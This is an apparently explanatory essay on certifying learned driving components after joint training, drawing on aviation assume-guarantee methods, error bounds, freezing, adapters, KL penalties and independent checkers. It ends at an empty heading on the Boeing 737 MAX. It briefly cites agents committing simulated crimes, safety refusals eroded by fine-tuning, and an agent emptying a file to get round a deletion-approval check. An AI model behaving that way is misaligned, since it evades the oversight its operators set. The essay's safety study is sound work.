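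Being in a group can also change a model's judgements. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), six models rated moral dilemmas alone and after discussion with one or two copies of themselves. After discussion, all six rated directly harming one person to benefit others as more acceptable, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Ratings of indirect harm didn't change significantly. The models only gave ratings from 1 to 7, so the results don't show how they would act. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), groups of 24 copies of a model had to agree on a word, and some groups settled on the word that a single copy tended to avoid.

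A model's behaviour can also improve when it runs alongside other models. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days and counted thefts, assaults and arson. These made up 4.6% of actions in a town where every agent ran Grok 4.1 Fast, and none in a town where every agent ran Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a town with four different models, Grok's rate fell to 0.4%, while Claude's rose to 0.04%, or 3 of 8,168 actions. The figures come from one representative run of each town, and all the agents in the Grok-only town died within four days, so the two Grok rates cover different periods.

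Akkil and colleagues recommend certifying models in representative mixtures rather than alone. Such a certificate would have to name the other models and their versions, since Grok's low rate in this mixture may not hold in another.

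## Writing a certificate that states when it applies

A certificate can list only the surroundings its author has thought of. Rushby (2001) examined this problem for aircraft in *Modular Certification*, a few years before DO-297 appeared, by asking whether engineers could certify one part alone, certify the rest of the aircraft alone, and then combine the two findings. Rushby concluded that for parts in general they can't.

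### Concorde's tyres

Rushby gives the example of the tyres on Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In normal use, the tyres transmit forces between the aircraft and the runway, and give off heat inside the aircraft after the wheels retract. A tyre maker could describe both effects, list the loads and speeds the tyre must withstand, and test for them. But a disintegrating tyre can pierce the fuel tanks in the wing. An ordinary interface description leaves this out, because engineers write these descriptions for working parts. The same tyre might pose no such danger on a different aircraft, so tests of the tyre alone can't show whether the danger exists.

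Rushby therefore narrowed his aim to certifying software functions that share a computer in a particular aircraft. Engineers would still examine each function in that aircraft, but they could rely on written assumptions about the other functions. For example, the software for the thrust reverser, which helps to slow the aircraft after landing, may use sensor data from the engine controller. Its certificate could rest on the assumption that the data are correct and recent, and the engine controller's certificate would have to guarantee this. In general, an assumption is what a component needs from its surroundings, and a guarantee is what the component provides if those needs are met.

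Computer scientists already used this method to show that programs work correctly. Certification must also show that nothing goes badly wrong when another part has failed, so Rushby set four conditions:

- Partitioning must limit a failed component to two kinds of harm, which are sending bad data and doing its own job badly. The protection has to come from outside, because nobody can trust failed software to respect limits.
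- Assume-guarantee reasoning must connect the components, with each one's guarantees meeting the others' assumptions.
- Each component needs separate assumptions and guarantees for normal and abnormal cases. The thrust reverser, for instance, must do something safe if the engine data stop.
- Failure must be controlled, so that a fault in one component doesn't lead to a worse fault in another. Rushby ranks guarantees by level, with 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for weaker guarantees. If a component has an internal fault at level 2 and its neighbours deliver level 2 or better, it must also deliver level 2 or better.

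Integrator C's car could break the last condition without any fault in the data link. If the detector loses some of its range and the planner brakes hard in response, the car's nose dips, the camera points at the road, the detector finds even less, and the planner brakes harder. In later slides, Rushby's *Beyond Integration* warns that engineers can overlook interactions like this one, which pass through the machine the software controls.

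### When two components rely on each other

Assume-guarantee reasoning can go wrong when two components each assume that the other works. Rushby's *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (2001) gives an example with two programs and two variables, x and y, that both start at 0. The first program waits until y is 1 and then sets x to 1. The second waits until x is 1 and then sets y to 1. Each program does its job if the other does, but when they run together, both wait forever.

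One solution is to put the assumptions in order of time. Suppose C's detector is reliable only if the car stays below 50 km/h, and the planner keeps the car below 50 km/h only if the detector is reliable. C would have to show two things for every time step t:

- If the speed was below 50 km/h at every step before t, the detector is reliable at step t.
- If the detector was reliable at every step before t, the speed is below 50 km/h at step t.

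Both properties must hold at the first step without any assumption, perhaps because the car is parked, since no step comes before it. They then hold at the second step, the third, and so on. Rushby used proof-checking software to confirm that a rule of this kind, devised by Ken McMillan, is sound, meaning it never leads to a false conclusion.

Maier proved in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that a sound circular rule that examines only one component at a time must fail to apply in some cases where its conclusion is true. C could therefore have a safe car but be unable to show it from separate findings about the two models. In *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues list circularity among the pitfalls for engineers who use commercial tools to check hardware designs.

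C can sometimes avoid the circularity by testing the detector on recorded images, which don't depend on the planner, and then testing the planner on the detector's output. The recordings must still resemble what the camera will see from the paths the planner chooses.

### Rushby's conditions and joint training

Rushby's analysis doesn't discuss training, so applying the four conditions to it is an inference.

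C's interface document describes the list of pedestrians that the detector sends to the planner. Joint training adds an influence in the other direction, from the planner to the detector's parameters. Like the pieces of a burst tyre, the training signal takes a route that an interface written for the running car doesn't cover. But engineers know about this route and can use it to make a system safer. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fine-tunes existing perception models in a driving simulator, using formal safety rules for the whole system.

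Partitioning doesn't block this route, because partitioning works only while the finished software runs. The closest equivalent during training is to freeze the detector and have a separate program confirm afterwards that the detector's file hasn't changed.

Assume-guarantee reasoning is also less reliable after joint training, because the models may adapt to each other's actual behaviour instead of the written interface. In the earlier example of distances reported 20% too long, each model gets what it needs from the other, but neither follows the written interface, so C must check each model against it. *CAMUS* (2019) argues that combining perception and reasoning in one model makes safety properties harder to formulate. It recommends a separate perception model, which developers could reuse with different reasoning modules without proving its properties again.

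Joint training can also remove the planner's responses to abnormal cases. Suppose Vendor B's planner slows the car whenever the detector reports a frozen image. If C's training situations include no frozen images, this response has no effect on the loss, and training can erase it while the driving score improves.

The condition on controlled failure may not hold if the planner learns to use details that the interface doesn't describe. In the earlier example, the planner braked sooner when the detector's confidence was 0.97 than when it was 0.93. A slightly dirty lens might lower the confidence without hiding anyone, and this minor fault in the detector would then cause a more serious one in the planner, which would brake late.

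### A certificate for the pedestrian detector

A useful certificate has to specify when it applies. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a certificate for a group of agents as a bound on reliability, the assumptions behind it, and its scope. The scope consists of the mix of tasks, the model versions and the way the agents are connected, and the certificate doesn't apply if any of these change. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) lists what the interface of a learned component should define, including units, coordinate systems, uncertainty, how long an output is valid, and what the component reports when it can't determine an answer.

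With these lists and Rushby's abnormal cases, Vendor A could write the following certificate. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry for the detector |
|---|---|
| Version | Detector 4.2, identified by a digital fingerprint of its parameter file; reports pedestrians at a confidence of 0.50 or more |
| Input range | Camera model K, 1.2 to 1.5 metres above the road; light of at least 1,000 lux; car at up to 50 km/h; pedestrian within 50 metres |
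| Mix of test encounters | 60% city, 30% suburb, 10% country road; 20% of pedestrians partly hidden |
| Output meaning | Distance in metres from the front bumper, correct to within 1 metre; confidence that the object is a pedestrian, and no other information; time of the image |
| Error rate | Misses at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, where a miss means no report within half a second of the pedestrian coming into range; at most 1 false alarm per hour |
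| Behaviour on bad input | Reports "unknown" within 0.1 seconds if the image is frozen, blocked or too dark |
| Permitted modifications | Any change to the planner; a lower confidence threshold, for the miss rate only |
| Suspended while | Any condition on the inputs is not met |
| Ends if | Anyone changes the parameters, including by joint training; Vendor A finds a serious error in its evidence |

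The input range gives a light level instead of "daylight" because C can measure the light level while the car is driving. The mix of encounters also matters. If C's cars drive mostly where parked vans hide people, the detector may miss more than 1 in 1,000 even though every image is in range.

The detector should report "unknown" differently from "nobody is there". If it sent an empty list in both cases, the planner might keep driving at full speed when the camera is blocked. The planner can use the time of the image to check whether the detector has stopped working. Rushby recommends that no component let another control its progress, so the planner shouldn't wait for a new list. It should read the latest one and treat it as "unknown" if it is too old.

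Lowering the confidence threshold can't raise the miss rate, because the detector will still report everyone it reported before and perhaps some others. False alarms will probably increase, so the permission covers only the miss rate. A change to the planner doesn't alter the detector, but C must check that the new planner doesn't take the car outside the input range or the mix of encounters.

Joint training of the detector ends this certificate, but Vendor A or C can reuse most of its text. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about language-model agents in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent*. After a model update, the contract keeps its structure, but its probabilities have to be measured again. Zheng and colleagues add that the rest of the system may not need complete re-verification if the new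 component meets the same contract at its interface. Vendor C could use this argument for a frozen planner, but not for one it retrained.

### Calculating the bound for the whole car

Suppose C has a certificate like this one for each model and wants to limit the share of pedestrian encounters in which the car fails. A failure requires at least one of three events: the detector misses the pedestrian, the planner fails on an input from its tested range, or the planner receives an input from outside that range. The chance that at least one event happens is no greater than the sum of their chances:

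P(failure) ≤ d + p + u,

where d is the chance of a miss, p is the chance of a planner failure on a tested input, and u is the chance of an input outside the tested range. The events don't have to be independent. If they overlap, the sum counts some encounters twice, which makes the bound higher than necessary but still true.

With both baseline versions and no inputs outside the range, this gives the same 1.5 in 1,000 as before:

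0.001 + 0.0005 + 0 = 0.0015.

C then retrains the detector with the planner frozen. New tests show that the detector still misses 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, but that it sends the planner unfamiliar inputs in 2% of encounters. The bound becomes

0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.02 = 0.0215.

This second bound is true if the familiar inputs are no harder on average than those in Vendor B's tests. But it is about 14 times the first one and nearly useless, because it counts every unfamiliar input as a failure. The planner may handle all of them correctly, in which case the real failure rate is at most 0.0015, or it may fail on every one. If C has promised at most 2 failures in 1,000 encounters, the bound can't show whether the car meets that limit.

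A better detector wouldn't help. *Pacti* (2023) presents software that works backwards from a requirement for the whole system and a contract for the controller to the detection rates that the perception model must reach. For C's target of 0.002, the same idea gives

d ≤ 0.002 − p − u.

With the baseline versions, d can be as high as 0.0015, so Vendor A's detector is good enough. When u is 0.02, the limit on d is negative, so even a perfect detector would not meet the requirement.

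C needs evidence about the planner's performance on the unfamiliar inputs. If the planner fails on a share q of them, the bound is d + p + uq. The bound stays at or below 0.002 only if q is at most 0.0005/0.02, or 2.5%. A planner that fails on 1% of unfamiliar inputs would bring the bound down to 0.0017. When the bound is too high, C can therefore use it to decide which tests to run next.

### Software that combines the evidence

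*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this kind of calculation with contracts for learned components. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. For C's original models that is 0.999 + 0.9995 − 1 = 0.9985, which is the same bound of 0.0015 expressed as a success rate. The tool also combines statistical confidence, so two findings at 95% confidence support a joint finding at 90.25% if the evidence for each is independent. The evidence might not be independent if both vendors used the same mislabelled recordings.

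A contract counts as met when its assumption is false. Vendor B's contract guarantees a safe path if the input is in the tested range, so an input outside that range can't violate it. After C retrains the detector, C could truthfully report that both contracts are met in at least 99.85% of encounters, even though the planner's contract guarantees nothing in 2% of them. To support a claim about the whole car, C must also show how often the detector's output is in the planner's tested range. ScenicProver guards against treating met contracts as enough evidence by requiring a proof that the combined contracts imply the claim about the whole system.

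Vin and colleagues tested the tool on a simulated emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three values. They assumed that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When two of the three values are accurate, the median must be accurate, whatever the camera's value is. Their proof of this covered 35% of the situations, and they spent all their simulation time on the rest. After eight hours they had shown that the system kept its distance in at least 94.59% of cases, compared with 91.55% when they tested it as a single unit for the same time.

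The method is promising, but 94.59% still allows a failure in about 1 case in 18. The result also depends on the manufacturers' guarantees being true, and it applies to the simulator rather than to real roads. Vin and colleagues claim that one advantage of working with components is that developers need to retest only those that changed. Joint training reduces this advantage because it can change several components at once.

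Bounds that make no assumption about how failures are related can also become uninformative as the number of components grows. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that if four agents each succeed 75% of the time and all must succeed, the group's guaranteed success rate is zero, since their failures might never coincide. Multiplying the four rates gives 32%, but this assumes that the agents fail independently. In an evaluation of 18,000 two-agent tasks, when at least one of two copies of the same model failed, both failed 90% of the time. Shared failures help when every agent must succeed, because fewer tasks fail in total, but they do harm when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

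Bhardwaj and colleagues show that filling the gap with a statistical model of how the failures are related can mislead. In their example, three components each succeed 60% of the time, and a standard model fitted to the results for each pair predicts that all three succeed together 39.2% of the time. Another pattern of failures matches the same pairs exactly but gives 33.0%. Collecting more data on pairs would make the estimate more precise, but it could still be wrong. It is better to record how components perform together on the same tasks. In one system with four stages, adding results for groups of three raised the guaranteed success rate from 24.6% to 41.2%. If C can run the complete system on enough tasks, it can count the failures directly.

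### Properties that nobody can define exactly

All these calculations require a clear definition of failure, which researchers can often provide for perception. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts", which give the set of outputs that a model might produce for each true state of the world. If a pedestrian is 30 metres away, for example, the set might contain every distance from 29 to 31 metres. The set has to include the model's actual output, at least in some part of its environment.

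There is no similar set for "harmless". The same instructions for mixing chemicals may help a teacher or a poisoner, and people disagree about many other cases. Zheng and colleagues note that even "maintain a safe distance" has a precise meaning only in a specified context, and that many open-ended tasks are difficult to specify at all. Language models can draft formal rules from ordinary text, but a valid formula may omit an important exception.

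Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts that weaken gradually, so that a small breach of an assumption causes only a small loss in the guarantee. This works for quantities such as time and distance, where engineers can measure the size of a breach. Nobody yet has a suitable way to measure differences in meaning. The number of changed words is a poor guide, because changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous and a complete rewrite may leave its meaning the same.

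A vendor can still certify something narrower than harmlessness. For the original LLaMA-2 in Lee and colleagues' experiment, it could state that a named classifier judged 10.4% of the model's responses to a particular set of harmful text requests to be harmful. This claim includes a model version, an input range and an error rate, and anyone can repeat the test after joint training. But adding the rates for a product's component models doesn't give an upper bound on the product's rate of harm. Users choose their own requests, and some will look for ones that produce harmful responses, so the mix in the test may not resemble the mix in use. Spera's example of the file reader and the email sender also shows that two agents can cause harm together even when neither does anything harmful alone.

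Rules about actions can be exact. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) turns rules about an agent's use of tools into small programs that check each call and always return the same result for the same sequence of calls. A company could use one to require approval before an agent deletes a file. The checker is separate from the language model, so joint training doesn't change it, and the rule can still apply to the new version. But the agent might learn to empty the file instead of deleting it, and the checker would allow this unless another rule prohibited it.

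## Choosing what joint training may change

Vendor A's certificate ends if joint training changes the detector's parameters, so Integrator C should decide before training which parameters may change and how far. If C freezes the detector, the car keeps the certified version. Allowing limited changes produces a new version, but the limits can make it more likely to pass when C repeats Vendor A's tests than if training were unrestricted.

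### Freezing the whole component

To freeze the detector, C sets the training software to update every parameter except the detector's. When C checks the detector's file afterwards, it must also compare any stored running averages of the detector's inputs, because these can change during training even when the parameters don't.

Freezing the detector preserves all of Vendor A's evidence about it, as long as the new planner doesn't take the car into harder conditions. How much freezing reduces performance depends on whether the frozen component's output contains what the rest of the system needs. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) froze a vision-language model and trained only the new part that produces the robot's movements. The robot scored 0%, which the researchers attribute to the frozen model never having learned from robot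 data. The loss was much smaller in *When to Switch* (2026), where a robot model succeeded in 33.0% of simulated tasks with the vision-language part frozen and 38.9% with joint training. The developers still froze that part in their main experiments because joint training needed far more memory and computation.

A component's training history may explain part of this difference. *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?* (Chand and Villa Floran, 2026) compares two families of robot models. Developers had originally trained the π models jointly, while Nvidia had kept the vision-language part of its GR00T models largely frozen. After adaptation to new simulated tasks, π0's success rate on long tasks was 30% with that part frozen and 85% when everything could change. For π0.5, the rates were 47% and 98%. The three newer GR00T models lost at most 6 percentage points from freezing. The families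 also differ in data, design and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But it suggests that if C trains its detector and planner jointly once, freezing the detector in the next product may reduce performance more than it otherwise would.

### Blocking the training signal at the interface

C can let the detector's output reach the planner while preventing the driving loss from changing the detector. The software treats that output as a constant when it computes the training step. Writing sg for this "stop-gradient" operation, the system computes

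f2(sg(f1(x; a)); b),

and the driving loss contributes nothing to the change in a. If the detector has no other loss, it is effectively frozen. Developers usually block the signal because they want to train the upstream model on something else.

Driess and colleagues call their version knowledge insulation. The vision-language model learns to answer questions about images and to predict movements written as tokens, while a separate action expert learns to produce smooth movements. Training on both forms of movement takes about 20% more computation, but π0, which lacks this arrangement, needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), the later π0.6 also uses insulation.

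For C, blocking would prevent the planner's training from pushing the detector to use a private code or ignore people who don't affect the car's path. If C trained the detector on detection, the detector would still change, so Vendor A's certificate would end. The driving score could also influence the detector indirectly if C saved several versions during training and kept the one that drove best.

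Blocking the signal doesn't always help. In one of Driess and colleagues' tasks, robots followed instructions better with the signal blocked, but in another, joint training on general image data worked well without blocking. Hancock and colleagues found that blocking made trajectory prediction substantially worse when the vision-language model didn't also learn to predict movements.

An integrator that wants to protect a component from changes during joint training has to block every path by which a training signal can reach it. *ForeDrive* (2026) describes a driving system in which one model predicts the future and a planner uses the predictions. Stopping the planner's training signal from entering the prediction model raised the planning score slightly, from 89.2 to 89.6, but the signal still changed the image encoder that both parts use, because it reached the encoder by a different path.

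### Small modules and partly frozen components

C could freeze both original models and train a small module between them, for instance one that smooths positions before they reach the planner. Vendor A's certificate would still cover the detector's output, but not what the module does with it. The planner's inputs would also change.

A module inside the detector has a different effect. A common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a layer's original table of parameters W in place and adds the product of two much smaller tables:

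W′ = W + BA.

Training changes only B and A. Removing them restores the baseline exactly, so a bad update is easy to undo, but the certificate doesn't apply while they are active.

An adapter with few parameters can still change behaviour a great deal. When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA with LoRA, it answered 31% of unsafe questions, compared with 26.5% when they trained all the language model's parameters. The two methods gave similar results once the researchers removed the harmful examples they found in the data. In *One Anchor for All*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) located neurons containing about 0.03% of a model's parameters. Switching these off raised the rate of unsafe responses to dangerous text from 19.57% to 50.98%, while scores on two general tests changed by less than one point. C therefore can't use the share of parameters it changed as evidence that the detector's miss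 rate has stayed the same.

Some methods restrict the direction of an adapter's changes as well as its size. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one such method, SafeLoRA, which compares a model's parameters before and after its original safety training. SafeLoRA then adjusts adapter updates that depart too far from the directions found this way. It needs both versions of the model but no safety data.

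Small modules don't always learn the new task. In *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (2025), LoRA preserved slightly more of a robot model's recognition ability than full training did. Training only the part that produces actions also preserved this ability, but the resulting model fitted the task poorly even in familiar scenes. The module's design also matters. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) reports that added trainable inputs let a robot model work with its vision-language part frozen, where an earlier design failed.

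C could also freeze some of the detector's layers and train the others. If the frozen layers come first, they compute the same features from an image as they did before. But Vendor A certified the final list of pedestrians, and the retrained later layers can still drop someone from it.

Researchers disagree about which layers to freeze. *MAPS* (2025) finds that freezing a robot model's vision encoder generally helps, while *VLM4VLA* (2026) reports that doing so lowered success on one simulated benchmark by 21 to 42 percentage points. *MAPS* also found that some choices improved one benchmark and harmed another, so C would have to test its own choice. C should also keep the chosen layers frozen throughout training. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) reports gains of 3.7% and 3.4% from freezing early layers during an intermediate stage, but the developers then unfroze the whole model for the final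 task.

### Penalising departure from the baseline version

Instead of freezing anything, C can run the baseline detector alongside the new one during training and penalise differences between their outputs, as Colasurdo and colleagues did with Janus-Pro:

loss = task loss + λ · average KL(new output ‖ old output).

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* that, when the training data included harmful examples, a general penalty of this kind could be too weak to preserve language models' refusals or too strong to let them learn the new task. They therefore applied the penalty only to tokens typical of refusals, such as "cannot". Across several models, 5.75% to 9.27% of attacks then succeeded on one benchmark and 13.5% to 29.5% on another, while task accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. C could similarly penalise the detector only for losing pedestrian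 reports, leaving it free to change in other ways.

A low average can hide a large change in rare cases. Suppose C trains on 1,000,000 pedestrian encounters, and in each one the baseline detector reports the pedestrian with probability 0.999, which just meets Vendor A's limit. After training, nothing has changed in 999,000 encounters. The other 1,000, or 0.1%, involve people in wheelchairs, and there the probability has fallen to 0.001. The divergence in each of those encounters is

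0.001 · ln(0.001/0.999) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/0.001) ≈ 6.9,

and the average over all encounters is

0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 6.9 = 0.0069.

The detector now misses 999 of the 1,000 people in wheelchairs, and its overall miss rate has doubled to 2 in 1,000. With λ = 1, the penalty adds 0.0069 to the loss, so training can lead to this change if it lowers the task loss by more than this amount.

The same average could come from a small change everywhere, with the detector missing about 6.6 in 1,000 pedestrians of every kind. In general, an average divergence of ε allows a divergence of up to ε/r in a share r of the cases. If the training data include no wheelchair users, the penalty doesn't limit how much the detector's output for them can change.

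Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. The theory in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a widely used training method, limits the divergence in every possible situation, but the practical method limits only the average. *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning for Continuous Control* (2019) measured the largest divergence under this method and found that it was up to two orders of magnitude above the set limit. Limiting each sample separately kept the measured maximum within bounds. But each measurement used 2,048 samples, so a situation that occurs once in 1,000 samples would appear only about twice.

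The situations in the average may also change during training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines the usual penalty as an average over the situations that the new model reaches. If C's new planner avoids narrow streets during training, the penalty gives little information about how it would drive in one.

A KL penalty gives one firm guarantee, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out. While the divergence stays finite, the new model can't produce any output to which the old model gave zero probability. This seldom helps with language models, which normally give every token at least a tiny probability.

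Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, replace the penalty with a hard limit. They calculate a range for each parameter such that the model meets a performance requirement as long as every parameter stays within its range. If training moves a parameter outside its range, the software moves it back to the edge. The guarantee holds whatever data the integrator trains on. Vendor A could therefore publish such ranges and extend its certificate to every version whose parameters lie within them.

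This would suit a miss rate, which is an average over a stated mix of encounters, but it wouldn't protect a rare group within that mix. The method also becomes less practical as networks get deeper, because the calculated worst case grows more pessimistic and the early layers can become almost frozen. The image tests used a small network or retrained only the last layer of a larger one.

### Continuing the component's original task

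C can mix Vendor A's labelled pedestrian images into joint training so that the detector is still being trained on detection. This requires Vendor A's data or similar data. *Beyond Data Scaling* tried several data mixtures for robot models and found that image captions helped most, probably because a caption describes many objects and their positions at once.

Replacement data can fail to protect the property. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained small models on medical, legal and financial text, with and without examples from a public safety dataset. In the models that already had safety training, adding the examples raised the success rate of harmful requests by 9.6 percentage points on average, and by up to 45. The runs with safety examples also used about four times as much legal and financial text, so the comparison wasn't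 quite equal.

If C can't get Vendor A's data, it can use the baseline detector as a teacher, training the new detector to match the baseline's reports on C's own images. *LinguDistill* (2026) tested this approach on a vision-language model that had lost some of its language ability. Training with the frozen original language model as teacher recovered that ability, while further training on mostly text did not. The experiment used one small model family and a single run for each version. C's new detector could also learn the baseline's mistakes and overlook the same people.

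### Restoring a property afterwards

C can also train without restrictions, measure the damage and try to repair it with further safety training, which can take little compute. Zong and colleagues repaired LLaVA in less than an hour on two processors. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment, though, safety examples that contained only text did little to prevent harmful answers to requests with images. After training on those examples, the model still answered 85.13% of harmful instructions that came with a harmless image, compared with 0.90% when the examples included images.

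The repair can also be limited to a small part of the model. Shi and colleagues trained only their small group of neurons, using safety examples in English. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the rate of unsafe responses to dangerous images fell from 27.71% to 8.07%, averaged over six languages.

Weight merging, which repaired refusals for Lee and colleagues and image understanding for Aissi and colleagues, avoids further training of the jointly trained model. One form, called task arithmetic, adds a safety-trained version's departure from the original:

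merged = jointly trained + λ · (safety-trained − original).

However, merging is unreliable. Paramkusham found that it left the success rate of harmful requests almost unchanged and made one model less truthful. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) reports that merging didn't recover the text ability the models had lost.

A repaired detector can miss different people even if its miss rate is unchanged, so after a repair C's lidar may no longer make up for the camera's misses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one gets wrong. The adapters trained in *MUSCLE* (2024) reduced such flips when developers replaced one language model with another, but didn't eliminate them.

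### A checker outside the training

C can also add a path checker like Waymo's and keep it out of joint training. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, where a simpler controller based on the older 747's control laws runs alongside the complex main controller and keeps the aircraft within the 747's limits.

This is harder in a car, where interpreting the sensor data is the most error-prone step. Jackson and colleagues want a checker to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to catch danger in a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional checker can't do all three. In snow, for example, a simple checker might brake for snowflakes. If it ignored small clusters of reflections, it might miss a motorcycle. Software that could tell the two apart would be hard to verify.

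In their solution, the main system finds the evidence and the checker only verifies it. The planner submits its proposed path with a selection of lidar readings, each electronically signed by the sensor. Every reading shows a clear line from the sensor to the point where the light bounced back. The checker confirms the signatures and makes sure the readings cover the path closely enough to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. It doesn't need to recognise snow, because the main system can choose readings whose light passed between the flakes. It also doesn't need to have its own pedestrian detector or trust C's.

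Such a checker can verify that the path is clear now, but it can't predict whether a child on the kerb will run into the road.

The checker must remain independent of the models it checks. Its rules should stay fixed, other software should not be able to alter it, and it should use sensor data that the models can't change. Its verdicts should also stay out of the training reward. If the planner earned a reward for every approved path, training would favour any dangerous path that the checker wrongly approved.

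Even an unchanged checker may become less effective after joint training. Suppose it blocked 99 of 100 dangerous paths from the old planner. The new planner might mostly propose paths like the one the checker missed. A proof that covers every possible path would still apply, but C would have to measure the checker's block rate again.

### The options for Integrator C

C could first freeze the detector and train only the planner. If the car drives well enough, Vendor A's certificate remains useful and C can concentrate on testing the planner. If not, C can try adding a module between the two models before it lets the detector change. If the detector has to change, C can combine several of the other methods, such as blocking the driving signal, continuing detection training and penalising lost reports.

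| What C does | Vendor A's certificate | Likely cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes the detector | Still applies under its conditions | Worse driving if the detector's list lacks something the planner needs | The new planner takes the car into harder conditions |
| Freezes the detector and adds a module after it | Covers the detector's output, not the module's | Another component to test | The module distorts a position or drops a pedestrian |
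| Blocks the driving signal and trains the detector on detection | Ends | The detector can't learn what the planner needs | The signal gets through by another path, or detection training raises the miss rate |
| Trains an adapter inside the detector | Ends, but applies again if C removes the adapter | May learn the task less well | A few parameters cause a large change |
| Freezes the detector's early layers | Ends | Trial and error to choose the layers | Later layers drop a pedestrian |
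| Penalises departure from the baseline | Ends, unless Vendor A has certified a range of versions | Running two detectors in training; less freedom to improve | The change falls on rare encounters |
| Continues detection training | Ends | Needs Vendor A's data, or the baseline detector as a teacher | The data leave out some certified conditions |
| Repairs the detector afterwards | Ends | Extra training, and possibly worse driving | The repair covers only some inputs, or the detector misses different people |
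| Adds an independent checker | No effect; the checker supports a separate claim that the path is clear | Unnecessary braking | The new planner proposes dangerous paths that the checker doesn't catch |

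## Finding which evidence a training run has made void

After joint training, Integrator C has new models in its car and a file of test results, many of which describe the old models. Some results are still valid, such as the camera's passed vibration test, because training didn't change the camera. To separate the valid results from the void ones, C can use change impact analysis, which aviation and other industries already apply to ordinary changes.

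### How engineers trace a change

Suppose Supplier Q's fuel software averages sensor readings over two seconds, and Q lengthens this to five because the display flickers. Q first describes the change from a baseline, the last released version. It then follows the links its engineers have recorded between the averaging code, the requirements it serves, the hazards behind those requirements and the tests that check them.

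One link leads to a requirement that the display be accurate to within 2%, so Q has to run the accuracy tests again. Another leads to the low-fuel warning. Nobody edited the warning, but it uses the average and now reacts later, so Q must show that it still reacts soon enough. No link connects the averaging code to the test of whether pilots can read the display in sunlight, so Q keeps that result.

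Car software developers use such links too. Eclipse S-CORE's *Impact Analysis Template* has engineers follow them to find the documents and software elements that a proposed change affects, and then state how they will verify each one.

The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) is the main guidance for airborne software. A developer who modifies approved software has to use section 12.1 of the software standard DO-178C to determine the extent of the change, its effects and the verification it requires, then carry out that verification and summarise the analysis in the certification documents. The FAA also expects developers to check the service history of old software before modifying or reusing it. By the same logic, C should ask Vendor A about known failures before training the detector further.

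A companion document, the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), lists non-code changes that the analysis should cover, including new tools, processors, configuration data and interfaces. It also lists unmodified requirements and code that the change affects, like Q's low-fuel warning.

The *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Change Impact Assessment and Affected areas Recommendations Report*, from the US aerospace industry association (AIA), describes the same approach and criticises aviation's security guidance for departing from it. That guidance based the documents a company had to submit on the severity of a possible attack on the product, regardless of what the company had changed. C would make a similar mistake if it retested only its most safety-critical model after every training run, because the run might have changed a different one.

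### Modified, affected or neither

Aircraft and their larger systems have a separate standard, SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). As Balashova (2024), in *Release of ARP4754B*, and Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* both describe it, a developer must put each element into one of four change categories, which determine the work required. In Q's aircraft, they might apply as follows:

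| Category | Example | What happens to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified and unaffected | The cabin-pressure software | Q's change gives no reason to repeat it |
| Affected | The low-fuel warning, which reads the new average | Someone must show that it still works with the new input |
| Modified | The averaging code | Q verifies the new version |
| New | A leak alarm, if Q adds one | Q has to produce all of it |

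EASA's non-binding memorandum *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) names ED-79B, the European edition of the standard, as the one the agency currently recognises. The FAA formally recognises only the previous edition, according to Jama Software.

For older products whose developers didn't follow a recognised standard, EASA wants the impact analysis to consider which original development records exist and what problems have appeared since. The developer must then show that the change is sound and that it hasn't made the existing product worse. An integrator can easily overlook the need to show that the existing product is no worse when an affected component's file is identical to the certified one.

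### The flight-control change on the Boeing 737 MAX

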